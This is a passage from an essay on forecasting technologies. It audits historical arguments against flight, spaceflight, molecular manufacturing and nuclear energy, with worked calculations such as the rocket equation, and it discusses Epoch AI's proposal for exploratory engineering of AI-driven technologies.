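He made a similar assumption about materials. In 1901 he wrote that a man-carrying machine might be possible with a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal could be no denser than 2.5 tons per cubic metre, slightly less than aluminium. No metal that light is stiff enough in so thin a sheet. The Wrights didn't need one, because the stiffness of their wings came mostly from the distance between the upper and lower wing. They stretched cotton over wooden ribs and joined the two wings with struts and diagonal wires, much as engineers brace a bridge. Chanute had used the same arrangement on a glider in 1896.

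Newcomb's warning about breakdowns also falsely assumed that a machine without power must drop. A glider has no engine and comes down gently. In 1853 one of Cayley's gliders carried his coachman across a small valley, possibly for as much as 500 yards. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made more than 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896. A gust eventually killed him, so flying was dangerous, but his glides showed that a machine could land safely without power.

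Newcomb also asked how a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second could ever stop. He got that speed by assuming a wing of only a hundred square feet. The Wrights' airplane had about five times that wing area and flew at about 45 feet per second. They also took off and landed into a strong wind, which made their ground speed much lower.

The essayist Gwern Branwen states in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology succeeds if any one method works. A critic could have been right that the Wrights' methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, and still wrong to conclude that people would not fly for centuries. If five independent methods each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

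In practice, methods are seldom independent. Every powered aeroplane needs a light engine, so a proof that no engine could be light enough would have ruled out all of them. Branwen accepts arguments of this kind, whether they come from a physical law or from a step that every method must include. Newcomb was therefore sensible to look at weight and power, which matter to any design. But he needed a limit on all engines and had only a comparison between larger and smaller copies of the same one.

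Branwen's principle does not help the inventor of a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules out every design. When no physical law rules out every design, one can refute a proof of impossibility by pointing to other designs, but this gives no reason to expect success soon.

### Birds as an existence proof and as a limit

People who believed in flying machines pointed to birds. In 1903, according to extracts that William Beaty posted to a physics mailing list, Newcomb replied that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". He argued that a bird has its own brain and nerves, while a flying machine has to carry a pilot, whom he counted as 150 pounds of dead weight. He was right that birds did not show how much a machine could carry.

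Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, had gone further in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888, using birds as evidence against flying machines. He argued that the heaviest flying birds weigh about fifty pounds at most, and that this was evidently the natural limit. Because he thought muscle was a better engine than any people could hope to build, he concluded that a flying machine could weigh no more than fifty pounds either, yet would weigh at least three or four hundred with its fuel and an engineer. Newcomb similarly wrote that the series of flying animals ends with the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal.

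One side used birds to prove that flight was possible, and the other used the same birds to argue that there was a limit on the weight that could fly. Birds are much weaker evidence for the limit. The heaviest bird proves that nothing heavier can fly only if one also knows what stops birds from growing larger and can show that the same cause would stop a machine.

Le Conte's answer depended on the claim that no engine could match muscle, but he had no measurement that covered future engines. In 1872 men turned the propeller of a French airship, and Chanute put their weight at about 2,000 pounds per horsepower, nearly 300 times the figure for Ader's engine. A bird's flight muscles produce far more power for their weight than a man turning a crank, but that doesn't show that engines can't produce even more. Birds also have to find food, lay eggs and take off without a runway, and any of these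 might limit their size.

Some extinct flying animals were larger than any living bird. Fossils found in Texas in 1971 belonged to *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile that many palaeontologists think weighed more than 200 kilograms. Le Conte could not have known about it, but he could have noticed he was assuming that no flying animal could be heavier than the heaviest one alive in his time.

### What people knew by 1903

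Some of the best evidence against Newcomb was several years old when he wrote. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim tested an 8,000-pound machine with a 363-horsepower steam engine on a railway track, with an upper set of rails to stop it from rising. According to Chanute, at 36 miles an hour the air supported the machine's whole weight, and in the last test it lifted hard enough to tear up about 100 feet of the upper track. Two years later Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew steam-driven models weighing 25 to 30 pounds for about three-quarters of a mile. Newcomb could reply that neither was a practical machine, since Maxim's could not fly freely and Langley's carried nobody. But these tests made it hard to maintain that the first flyer would be a tiny device built by a watchmaker.

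In the 1906 chapter, Newcomb inferred that the problem of landing was probably insurmountable, partly because Maxim had never followed up his experiment. Chanute had a better explanation, that the machines of Maxim, Ader and Langley had failed because they were not stable enough.

Wilbur Wright had identified balance and steering as the unsolved problem in a lecture to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, the month of Newcomb's first article. In the printed lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he said that people already knew how to build wings that could carry an engine and a pilot, and engines light enough to drive them. Once somebody solved balance and steering, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived, because the other difficulties were minor.

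Wilbur was too optimistic about the wings. His glider that summer had produced only about a third of the lift he had calculated. That autumn he and his brother Orville built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of small model wings of many shapes. They found that a standard figure for air pressure, which engineers had used since the eighteenth century, was about 50% too high. Correcting it made flight look harder, so an audit can weaken the case for a technology as well as the case against it. The correction also let the brothers design better wings. Their 1902 glider flew well, and the pilot could control it by twisting the wings and moving a rudder.

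A glider also lets engineers estimate how powerful an engine an aeroplane needs. Suppose it sinks one foot for every seven it travels forward, roughly what the Wrights achieved. To fly level, it needs a thrust of one-seventh of its weight, which for 750 pounds is 107 pounds. Producing that thrust at 45 feet per second takes 8.8 horsepower, since one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second. If the propellers waste a quarter of the engine's power, the engine has to produce about 12 horsepower.

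The Wrights' aeroplane, the Flyer, matched this estimate closely:

| Feature of the 1903 Flyer | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Weight without pilot | 605 pounds (274 kg) |
| Weight with pilot | 750 pounds (340 kg) |
| Wing area | 510 square feet (47 m²) |
| Engine power | 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight | 180 pounds (82 kg) |

The Flyer's engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, twice as much as Ader's. The Flyer succeeded because better wings and propellers let each horsepower carry 62 pounds, compared with 27 in Ader's machine and 22 in Maxim's. Newcomb was right that a light metal would help, since the engine had an aluminium crankcase, but manufacturers had been producing aluminium cheaply for more than a decade.

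Langley's own attempt to fly a full-sized machine misled people. The machine fell into the Potomac River straight after launch on 7 October 1903. Two days later, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial in *The New York Times*, called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". It joked that if evolution took a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flyer, mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to make a machine that flew. People now unfairly quote this as a serious forecast. But the editorial also mentioned the relation between weight and strength in materials, which was Newcomb's premise, as a remaining obstacle.

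Langley's machine failed a second time on 8 December. Chanute blamed the launching gear for both failures and said they did not prove the machine worthless. On 17 December, the Wrights made four flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

### From "impossible" to "not useful"

By 1908 Newcomb accepted that people could fly but argued that flying would be of little use. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), a New Zealand newspaper editorial, summarises his article in the September issue of the British review *The Nineteenth Century*. He wrote that an aeroplane would need larger wings to carry more, which would weaken it and make it unmanageable. It also couldn't stop in mid-air for repairs. An airship could, but it would have to be at least half a mile long and 600 feet across to compete with steamships. He thought aeroplanes would be useless in war and airships useful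 mainly for reconnaissance.

This was less of a change than it seems, because Newcomb had already made the economic argument in 1901 and could still rely on it when the first part of his case failed. He had written then that a flying machine would hardly get someone from Boston to New York faster or more cheaply than the train, and that even a new metal or force would give us a machine that could carry only its owner.

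The second part was partly right. Ships still carry almost all intercontinental freight by weight, and giant airships never replaced them. But Newcomb judged aircraft mainly by the cost of moving a load, and many passengers and senders of mail would pay extra for speed. By the late 1950s more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea. A forecaster should treat a move from "impossible" to "not useful" as a new argument with its own premises. If its author was wrong about the physics, that is a reason to check those premises carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false.

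### Three quotations to check

The physicist Lord Kelvin may never have said that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", though collections of failed predictions often include the line. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website at the University of St Andrews, dates it to 1895, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists it as a misquotation with no known authentic source. Kelvin certainly wrote, in a letter of 8 December 1896 declining to join the Aeronautical Society, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. The letter gives no reasons, so it shows that an eminent physicist was wrong about flight but contains no argument to test.

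Newcomb, too, is credited with a doubtful quotation, which calls heavier-than-air flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History notes that people always quote it without a source. His sentence about "no possible combination" is genuine and appears in the 1906 book. He applied the word "known" to the substances, machinery and forces in that sentence, so leaving it out turns a claim about existing means into a claim about all time.

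In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Orville's biographer Fred Kelly later gave the figure as a thousand years, so the exact words are uncertain. The brothers had just left North Carolina after a discouraging season with a glider that produced too little lift. Weeks later, Wilbur gave the Chicago lecture in which he correctly named balance and steering as the main unsolved problem. He understood what was missing better than almost anyone alive, but his estimate was still wrong by decades.

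## Showing that known physics is enough, with spaceflight as the case

Finding a flaw in an argument against a technology doesn't show that anyone can build it. For positive evidence, a forecaster can use exploratory engineering, which means calculating from known physics what people could build before they have the means to build it. Unlike an ordinary engineering design, which leads to a product, an exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, as LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains.

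The American engineer Eric Drexler, who named the method, illustrates it with early rocketry. In a passage reprinted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he writes that engineers in the early twentieth century lacked the expertise and metalworking techniques to build large space vehicles, but they understood the physics of rocket propulsion well. They could therefore work out what such a vehicle would do.

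One workable design is enough, so the designer doesn't need to find the best or cheapest version and can use simple parts and leave wide margins for error.

### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. Suppose it has mass *m* and throws out a small mass Δ*m* at speed *u* relative to itself. Because total momentum stays the same, the rocket gains a speed Δ*v* such that *m*Δ*v* = *u*Δ*m*. A kilogram of gas adds more speed late in the burn, when there is less rocket left to push. Adding up all these small gains, from the starting mass *m*₀ to the final mass *m*₁, gives

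*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), or equivalently *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(*v*/*u*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. In words, the final speed depends only on how fast the exhaust leaves and on how many times its final mass the rocket weighs at the start. Each time a designer wants to add another *u* to the final speed, the starting mass has to grow 2.718 times.

An object leaving the Earth's surface needs a speed of 11.2 km/s to coast away without falling back. To reach that speed, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s must start at about 13 times its final mass (*v*/*u* = 2.55). With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, it must start at about 270 times its final mass (*v*/*u* = 5.6).

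| Exhaust speed | Roughly typical of | Starting mass ÷ final mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km/s | American test engines of the early 1930s | 1,750 |
| 2.0 km/s | Germany's V-2 near the ground | 270 |
| 3.0 km/s | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 42 |
| 4.4 km/s | The best hydrogen and oxygen engines | 13 |

These figures leave out air resistance and the thrust a rocket uses to hold itself up as it climbs, so a real rocket needs more propellant.

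The final mass also includes the empty tanks and engines. If these weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, a rocket with no cargo starts at only 11 times its empty mass, short of the 13 it needs. Engineers get round this by stacking one rocket on another and dropping the lower one when its tanks are empty. Each stage then has to supply only half the speed, which takes a mass ratio of √13, about 3.6. On the same assumption about tanks and engines, the whole stack weighs about 23 tonnes for every tonne of cargo, which is expensive but physically possible.

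### Tsiolkovsky's conclusion in 1903

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, derived this equation in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903). He first used calculations to rule out two alternatives to the rocket. A small balloon able to lift a kilogram of instruments to 27 kilometres would need a skin a fifth as heavy as cigarette paper. A gun as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in theory throw a shell 300 kilometres up. But everything inside the shell would weigh about a thousand times its normal weight during the launch, whereas a rocket can reach the same speed more gradually.

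He estimated the exhaust speed by assuming that all the heat from burning hydrogen and oxygen went into the motion of the gas, which gave 5.7 km/s. He concluded that propellant weighing three times as much as the rest of the rocket would bring it almost to the speed needed to circle the Earth, and that propellant weighing six times as much as the rest would be nearly enough for it to leave the Earth forever.

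Tsiolkovsky knew that 5.7 km/s was somewhat too high, partly because the liquids start out very cold. At the 4.4 km/s that engineers eventually reached, leaving the Earth takes about twelve times the remaining mass in propellant, twice his figure. His conclusion still held because people can build rockets that carry even the larger amount. He also hoped that undiscovered light elements might release far more energy, but his calculations didn't rely on them.

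He suggested steering with a gyroscope and with vanes in the exhaust, both of which later rockets used, but wrote that the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had done. He had established that the parts still missing from a working spacecraft were matters of engineering. The first rocket to reach space, a V-2, flew 41 years later.

### A vacuum, nitroglycerine and a million tons

The American physicist Robert Goddard published his own theory of rockets in 1919 and suggested that one might reach the Moon. In a 1920 editorial, *A Severe Stain on Credulity*, *The New York Times* accepted that his rocket could carry instruments to the top of the atmosphere. But it said that explosions could not speed the rocket up once it had left the air, because the rocket needed "something better than a vacuum against which to react".

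This misapplies a real law, because a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, which carries momentum backward whether or not there is air behind it. Goddard (1921) replied in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* that the push in his experiments was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure, as expected, because air gets in the way of the exhaust. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

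The New Zealand scientist Alexander Bickerton got the physics right but asked the wrong question. Darling's *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)* reproduces a 1926 passage in which he calculated that a gram of anything moving at escape speed has 15,180 calories of energy. A gram of nitroglycerine, which he called our most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500. Since the explosive couldn't lift even itself away from the Earth, he called the proposal "basically impossible".

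Clarke answered Bickerton in a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* that Arsov (2025) excerpts at length in *Quotes*. His first objection was that nitroglycerine, though violent, holds less energy per pound than kerosene and liquid oxygen. That is true but does not by itself show that a Moon rocket was possible, because even hydrogen and oxygen release only about 3,800 calories per gram, a quarter of what Bickerton demanded. Clarke's second and decisive objection was that the fuel does not have to escape from the Earth, because the rocket burns most of it near the ground and leaves it behind.

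Clarke wrote that each pound of payload would need at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine to escape Earth. The rocket equation gives a larger figure because the exhaust carries away much of the energy. If all of nitroglycerine's energy went into its exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 km/s, and each pound that escaped would need about 23 pounds of explosive. Bickerton stopped before calculating this ratio, much as Newcomb stopped short with his scaling law. The Soviet probe Luna 2 reached the Moon in 1959, and its rocket burned several hundred tons of propellant to carry a payload of about half a ton.

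J. W. Campbell of the University of Alberta calculated in the *Philosophical Magazine* in January 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at launch to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Arthur C. Clarke found no fault with the mathematics, but Campbell had chosen a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel just holding itself up.

A rocket that accelerates slowly needs much more propellant to escape Earth. Tsiolkovsky had shown that if a rocket climbs straight up with a thrust of twice its weight, gravity cancels half the speed that its propellant would otherwise give it. To make up the loss, the propellant has to supply twice the speed, which squares the mass ratio. At an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, the ratio needed for escape rises from 13 to about 160. This calculation treats gravity as constant, so it somewhat overstates the loss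 on a long climb. With a thrust only slightly greater than the weight, the ratio becomes impractically large.

Apollo shows how far off Campbell's answer was. The Saturn V weighed about 3,000 tonnes at launch, and a capsule of about 5 tonnes came back, a ratio of 600 to 1. Campbell's ratio was about two billion to 1, more than three million times too high. An exponential formula magnifies errors in its assumptions, so a forecaster who gets an absurd result should vary each input before believing it.

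### What Woolley meant by "utter bilge"

The astronomer Richard Woolley is famous for dismissing spaceflight a year before the first satellite. He first wrote about it twenty years earlier, in a *Nature* review of a book by Philip Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society. In that review, *Interplanetary Travel* (Woolley, 1936), he made a better argument than Bickerton. He knew that a rocket gets lighter as it burns its fuel, but objected that sending 20 tons to Venus and back would take a rocket of 20 million tons.

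Such figures arise because the speeds needed for each leg of a journey add up, so the mass ratios multiply. If leaving the Earth requires a ratio of 13 and another leg requires the same, the two together require a ratio of 169. Woolley also assumed that the travellers would have to assemble their return rocket on the planet's surface, and doubted that a parachute could survive re-entry into the Earth's atmosphere.

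Apollo avoided both problems. Its crews left the return ship in orbit around the Moon and descended to the surface in a small lander. When they came back to Earth, air resistance slowed the capsule while a thick shield protected it from the heat by charring away, and the parachutes opened only near the end. Woolley himself had come close to the second solution when he remarked that the heat might only pit the surface of a thick-walled rocket.

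His verdict was milder than its reputation. He called Cleator's whole procedure "essentially unpractical", but he was judging interplanetary travel "under present conditions" and said that a safe way to release atomic energy would change the situation. He also proposed sending a rocket a hundred miles up to record the Sun's ultraviolet light, which the atmosphere blocks. In 1946 American scientists photographed part of that spectrum from a captured V-2. Clarke quoted the review as a blunder but left these passages out.

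Woolley made the "utter bilge" remark in January 1956, when he landed in London to become Astronomer Royal. That week Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, reported that he had applied the words to "all this talk of interplanetary travel". Watson gives a fuller version in *Reaching for the Stars*, in which Woolley adds that nobody will ever put up enough money, and that the same sum spent on astronomical equipment would teach us much more about the universe. Dworetsky, an astronomer at University College London, gave another fuller version in a 2004 letter to *Times Higher Education*. In it, Woolley condemned "all this writing about space travel" and said that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. Dworetsky adds that Woolley was well aware of the plans to launch small satellites.

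The versions of Woolley's remark differ in wording, but in the two fuller ones he objects that a Moon trip would not be worth the money. People soon took him to mean that it was physically impossible. By May 1957, a reviewer in The Spectator was listing Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, among those who "hotly deny the possibility" of space travel.

He was roughly right about the price. The United States spent about $25 billion on Apollo, not far below the roughly $30 billion it had spent on the Korean War. But he was wrong that nobody would pay, because rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the country a reason to spend the money that had little to do with what astronomers could learn.

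### Dates, costs and demand

Spaceflight enthusiasts knew the physics better than most of their critics, but they were still not good at forecasting dates or costs. In 1930 the French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie expected rockets to carry people from Paris to New York in 24 minutes "well within five years", according to the Evening Post's *Astral Fireworks* (1930). He estimated that a Moon rocket would cost £400,000 to build. Apollo cost several thousand times as much, even after adjusting for inflation.

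A 1938 newspaper report, *Rocket Ship Plans*, shows that people could calculate a Moon rocket's weight more accurately than its cost. The ship it describes, based on a British Interplanetary Society plan, would weigh 5,000 tons, burn hydrogen and oxygen in three successive charges, and carry a 20-ton cabin to the Moon for £20 million. The launch weight was within a factor of two of the Saturn V's, but the cost was too low by a factor of about a hundred.

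Physics sets the minimum energy needed for spaceflight, but energy is a tiny part of the cost, and the rest can't be calculated from the equations of motion. Clarke (1969) estimated that lifting a person away from the Earth takes about ten dollars' worth of energy. The fuel in a Saturn V was also cheap. The money went on precisely shaped metal and electronics, on a rocket that flew only once, and on the people who designed and tested it.

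Clarke's own best-known piece of exploratory engineering was his 1945 proposal for communications satellites in the magazine *Wireless World*. The higher a satellite flies, the longer it takes to go round the Earth. The radius *r* of its orbit, measured from the Earth's centre, follows from *r*³ = *GMT*²/4π², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Earth's mass and *T* the time for one orbit. If *T* is one rotation of the Earth, *r* is about 42,000 kilometres. A satellite in an orbit of that radius over the equator stays above the same spot, and three of them, evenly spaced, can relay signals to almost everywhere except the polar regions.

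The first satellite to hold such a position went up in 1964. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he imagined large stations with crews, partly because somebody would have to replace the radio valves. He did not foresee that transistors would let a small unmanned satellite do the job. He also didn't expect results soon. In the extracts that Arsov reprints, he says he would at least have tried to patent the idea if he had dreamed that the first experimental models would be working while he was still in his forties.

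In a novel he wrote in 1947, he correctly predicted that the first rocket would hit the Moon in 1959, but he put the first manned satellite in 1970 and the first Moon landing in 1978, both nine years too late. He admitted that he had also underestimated the cost, and thought this was fortunate because the true figure would have discouraged everyone in the 1930s.

He also did not foresee that people would reach the Moon and then stop going. After December 1972, nobody landed there for more than half a century. Calculating that a technology is possible gives no reason to think that people will want it or keep wanting it.

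### Molecular manufacturing

Rockets make exploratory engineering look easier than it is, because most of the analysis needs only one short equation and a few measured numbers. Drexler has applied the method to a much harder case, molecular manufacturing (also called atomically precise manufacturing), which would use tiny machines to build objects by bringing molecules together at chosen places. He introduced the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", with Tsiolkovsky as his precedent.

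According to Foresight Institute's *Part I*, he argued from known physics and from calculated and measured chemistry, as well as citing living cells as an existence proof. His designs included bearings, gears and robot arms made of stiff, diamond-like materials, working in a vacuum. An arm would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until a bond formed.

Heat makes every such arm tremble, typically by √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so a stiff enough arm can aim at a particular atom, and heat alone doesn't rule out the design.

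Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the chemistry was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a reaction involves many atoms around the site of the new bond, so a machine would need many fingers to control them all. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

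In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. The solid workpiece would hold most of the atoms in place, and the arm would only have to bring one reactive group to the right spot. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins in a programmed order without fingers. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips, and that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the way one wants.

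Smalley's argument relied on an extra assumption, that a machine would need many "fingers" to control a chemical reaction. Experiments had already shown that this isn't always true. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond single carbon monoxide molecules to single iron atoms. But Smalley was right that the ribosome doesn't prove Drexler's factories are possible. It shows that molecular machines can assemble proteins from a fixed set of parts, while the factories would have to build other materials, in other conditions, much faster.

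A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to build it. A useful factory would therefore need an enormous number of arms, which other machines would have to make.

Errors add to the difficulty. If each placement goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that a part made in *N* placements has no flaw is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*pN*). If parts take a million placements each, an error rate of one in a million leaves 37% of them perfect. At one in a hundred thousand, fewer than one part in 20,000 is perfect. The builder could test parts and discard the bad ones, or design parts that tolerate flaws, but whether either is practical depends on error rates nobody has measured for these machines.

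The US National Academies examined molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee did not find that any physical law forbade it. It concluded that people could do theoretical calculations but could not yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. It recommended funding experiments to connect the abstract models to real results.

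Progress since then has been slow. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order, but it took roughly half a day to add each one, while a ribosome adds several every second. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the risks of the technology, found little agreement on whether, how, or when it could be developed.

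People have used machines to make some chosen chemical bonds one at a time, but whether machines could run Drexler's fast, general-purpose factory remains open. Calling the factory distant rather than impossible is reasonable, since nobody has named a physical law that forbids it. The case for it is still weaker than Tsiolkovsky's case for the rocket, because he could get the exhaust speed wrong by almost a third and still be right, while the factory depends on many reactions that all have to work.

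### Epoch AI's case for more calculations

Interest in such calculations has revived because some forecasters expect AI to invent technologies much faster than people do. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become but much less about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It recommends that researchers pick one technology, define it concretely, and state their assumptions about the AI systems, such as their number, speed and access to physical equipment. Researchers would then estimate how long those systems would take, or what resources they would need, to develop it.

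The group found only one public example of the kind of work it wants. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and calculated that the system could double in size on a timescale of weeks. An older study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg comes close but makes no explicit assumptions about AI. They used a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

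Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites to show that exploratory engineering can work. It admits that it selected these examples to make its point, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts. The British Interplanetary Society's Moon ship is a less flattering example. According to *"Space Ship" Plan*, the society said in 1939 that engineers could build the ship "with complete confidence" after 10 to 15 years of properly funded ground experiments. That version relied on bundles of solid-fuel rockets, and nobody has ever built anything like it. Tsiolkovsky's success shows that the method can work, but we would need a count of designs like the Moon ship to know how often it does.

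Epoch AI defends the method partly by arguing that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than saying when it will exist. But the method's third step requires estimating how long the work would take, which is the kind of estimate that Esnault-Pelterie and Clarke got wrong. Assuming a supply of tireless AI workers removes some of the uncertainty about labour but leaves the uncertainty about how many experiments will fail and how long each one will take.

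The essay's best argument uses human experts as a lower bound on what advanced AI could achieve. Nobody knows how to model a system far cleverer than people, but forecasters can estimate what a billion AI systems would achieve if each merely matched the best human experts. If those systems could develop molecular manufacturing within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. But if they would fail, cleverer systems might still succeed, so this kind of calculation can support "possible" much more firmly than "never".

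## Naming the missing discovery, with nuclear fission as the case

Tsiolkovsky could calculate what a rocket would do because chemists had measured the energy in its fuel and knew how to burn it. In the early 1930s, physicists had measured the energy inside atoms but knew no way to release it fast enough to be useful, and they could not calculate whether one existed. They could still work out what the missing process would have to do, and therefore which discovery to watch for.

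### What physicists knew by 1933

By 1903, the heat from radium had shown that its atoms hold a great deal of energy. According to Kragh's *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (2012), the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy suspected that all atoms do, not just radioactive ones. But nobody found a way to make radium release its energy faster.

Rutherford did learn to change atoms artificially. In 1919 he reported that alpha particles, the helium nuclei that radium emits, could knock hydrogen nuclei out of nitrogen. His colleague Patrick Blackett photographed about 420,000 alpha-particle tracks and found only eight transmutations, about one in 50,000.

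In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, some 70 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 250,000 volts. But at that voltage only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus, because nuclei repel protons and most protons lose their energy to the electrons in the target. The splits therefore released less than a ten-millionth of the energy put into the beam.

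James Chadwick discovered the neutron in the same laboratory that year. It has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it as they do protons and alpha particles. But physicists could make neutrons only by bombarding elements such as beryllium with alpha particles, which was itself very inefficient. At the end of 1932, a reasonable person would have said that atomic power broke no known law but that nobody knew how to produce it.

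### What Rutherford called moonshine

Rutherford spoke about this work to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) reproduces the report in *The Times*. Rutherford said that a reaction might yield much more energy than the proton supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

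He was describing proton beams, and he was right about them. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. Albert Einstein made a similar point about efficiency when he compared splitting atoms to shooting birds in the dark.

Versions of the remark differ in how much they rule out. In Invention and Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford limits it to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. In a 1939 biography, he says of commercial atomic energy that "we are not likely ever" to achieve it. If he did say "ever", he went well beyond his evidence, because a calculation about beams doesn't cover methods that use no beam. Newspapers quickly dropped the context. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealanders that experiments had proved hopes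 of atomic energy to be moonshine, without mentioning protons.

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately thought otherwise. In a passage quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared someone might release the energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, later recalled Rutherford advising him to keep an eye on nuclear research because it might one day matter for the country's defence.

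This evidence makes it likely that Rutherford took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that he was hiding anything in 1933. Someone who puts the chance of a new weapon at one in fifty can sincerely tell the public not to expect it and still speak privately to an official about it. What he said about proton beams was true, so we don't need a hidden motive to explain why he said it, and the idea that he followed a deliberate policy is a conjecture. A forecaster can check the argument about beams without knowing what Rutherford privately believed.

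### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls realizing, as he crossed Southampton Row, that he needed "an element which is split by neutrons and which would emit two neutrons" for each one it absorbed. A large enough mass of that element could sustain a chain reaction.

Rutherford's calculation assumed that the experimenter has to supply every projectile, but a chain reaction needs only the first few and produces the rest itself. If one neutron leads to two, and those to four, there are about a thousand neutrons after ten steps, a million after twenty, and after 81 about as many as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium. It then hardly matters how inefficiently the experimenter made the first one. Europhysics News (2011) makes much the same point, that the moonshine remark is true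 of a single reaction but a chain reaction changes the situation.

Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way, so he had not shown that atomic power was possible. But he had reduced a vague question about the energy in atoms to one a laboratory could answer. He thought £2,000 would pay for equipment and someone to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

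In March 1934 Szilard sent Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company, a novel by H. G. Wells that predicted atomic energy. His covering letter called the prediction moonshine, but added that the physicists' conclusive arguments against new sources of energy might "miss the point". That summer the research laboratories of the General Electric Company (1934) turned down his more modest proposal to make radioactive substances with neutrons. They objected that it would take an enormous number of original particles to produce each useful one. Szilard replied that their figure was wrong by a factor of at least ten million. The laboratories were right to ask about efficiency, because this process had no chain reaction to make up for a low initial yield.

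Szilard's candidates for a chain reaction were wrong. He favoured beryllium because a published value for the mass of helium made it look unstable, but the value was mistaken, and knocking an extra neutron out of beryllium uses energy. In a worked example in his 1934 patent application, carbon and beryllium exchanged neutrons and hypothetical double neutrons. A sceptic could fairly have rejected that design and still accepted his general condition for a chain reaction.

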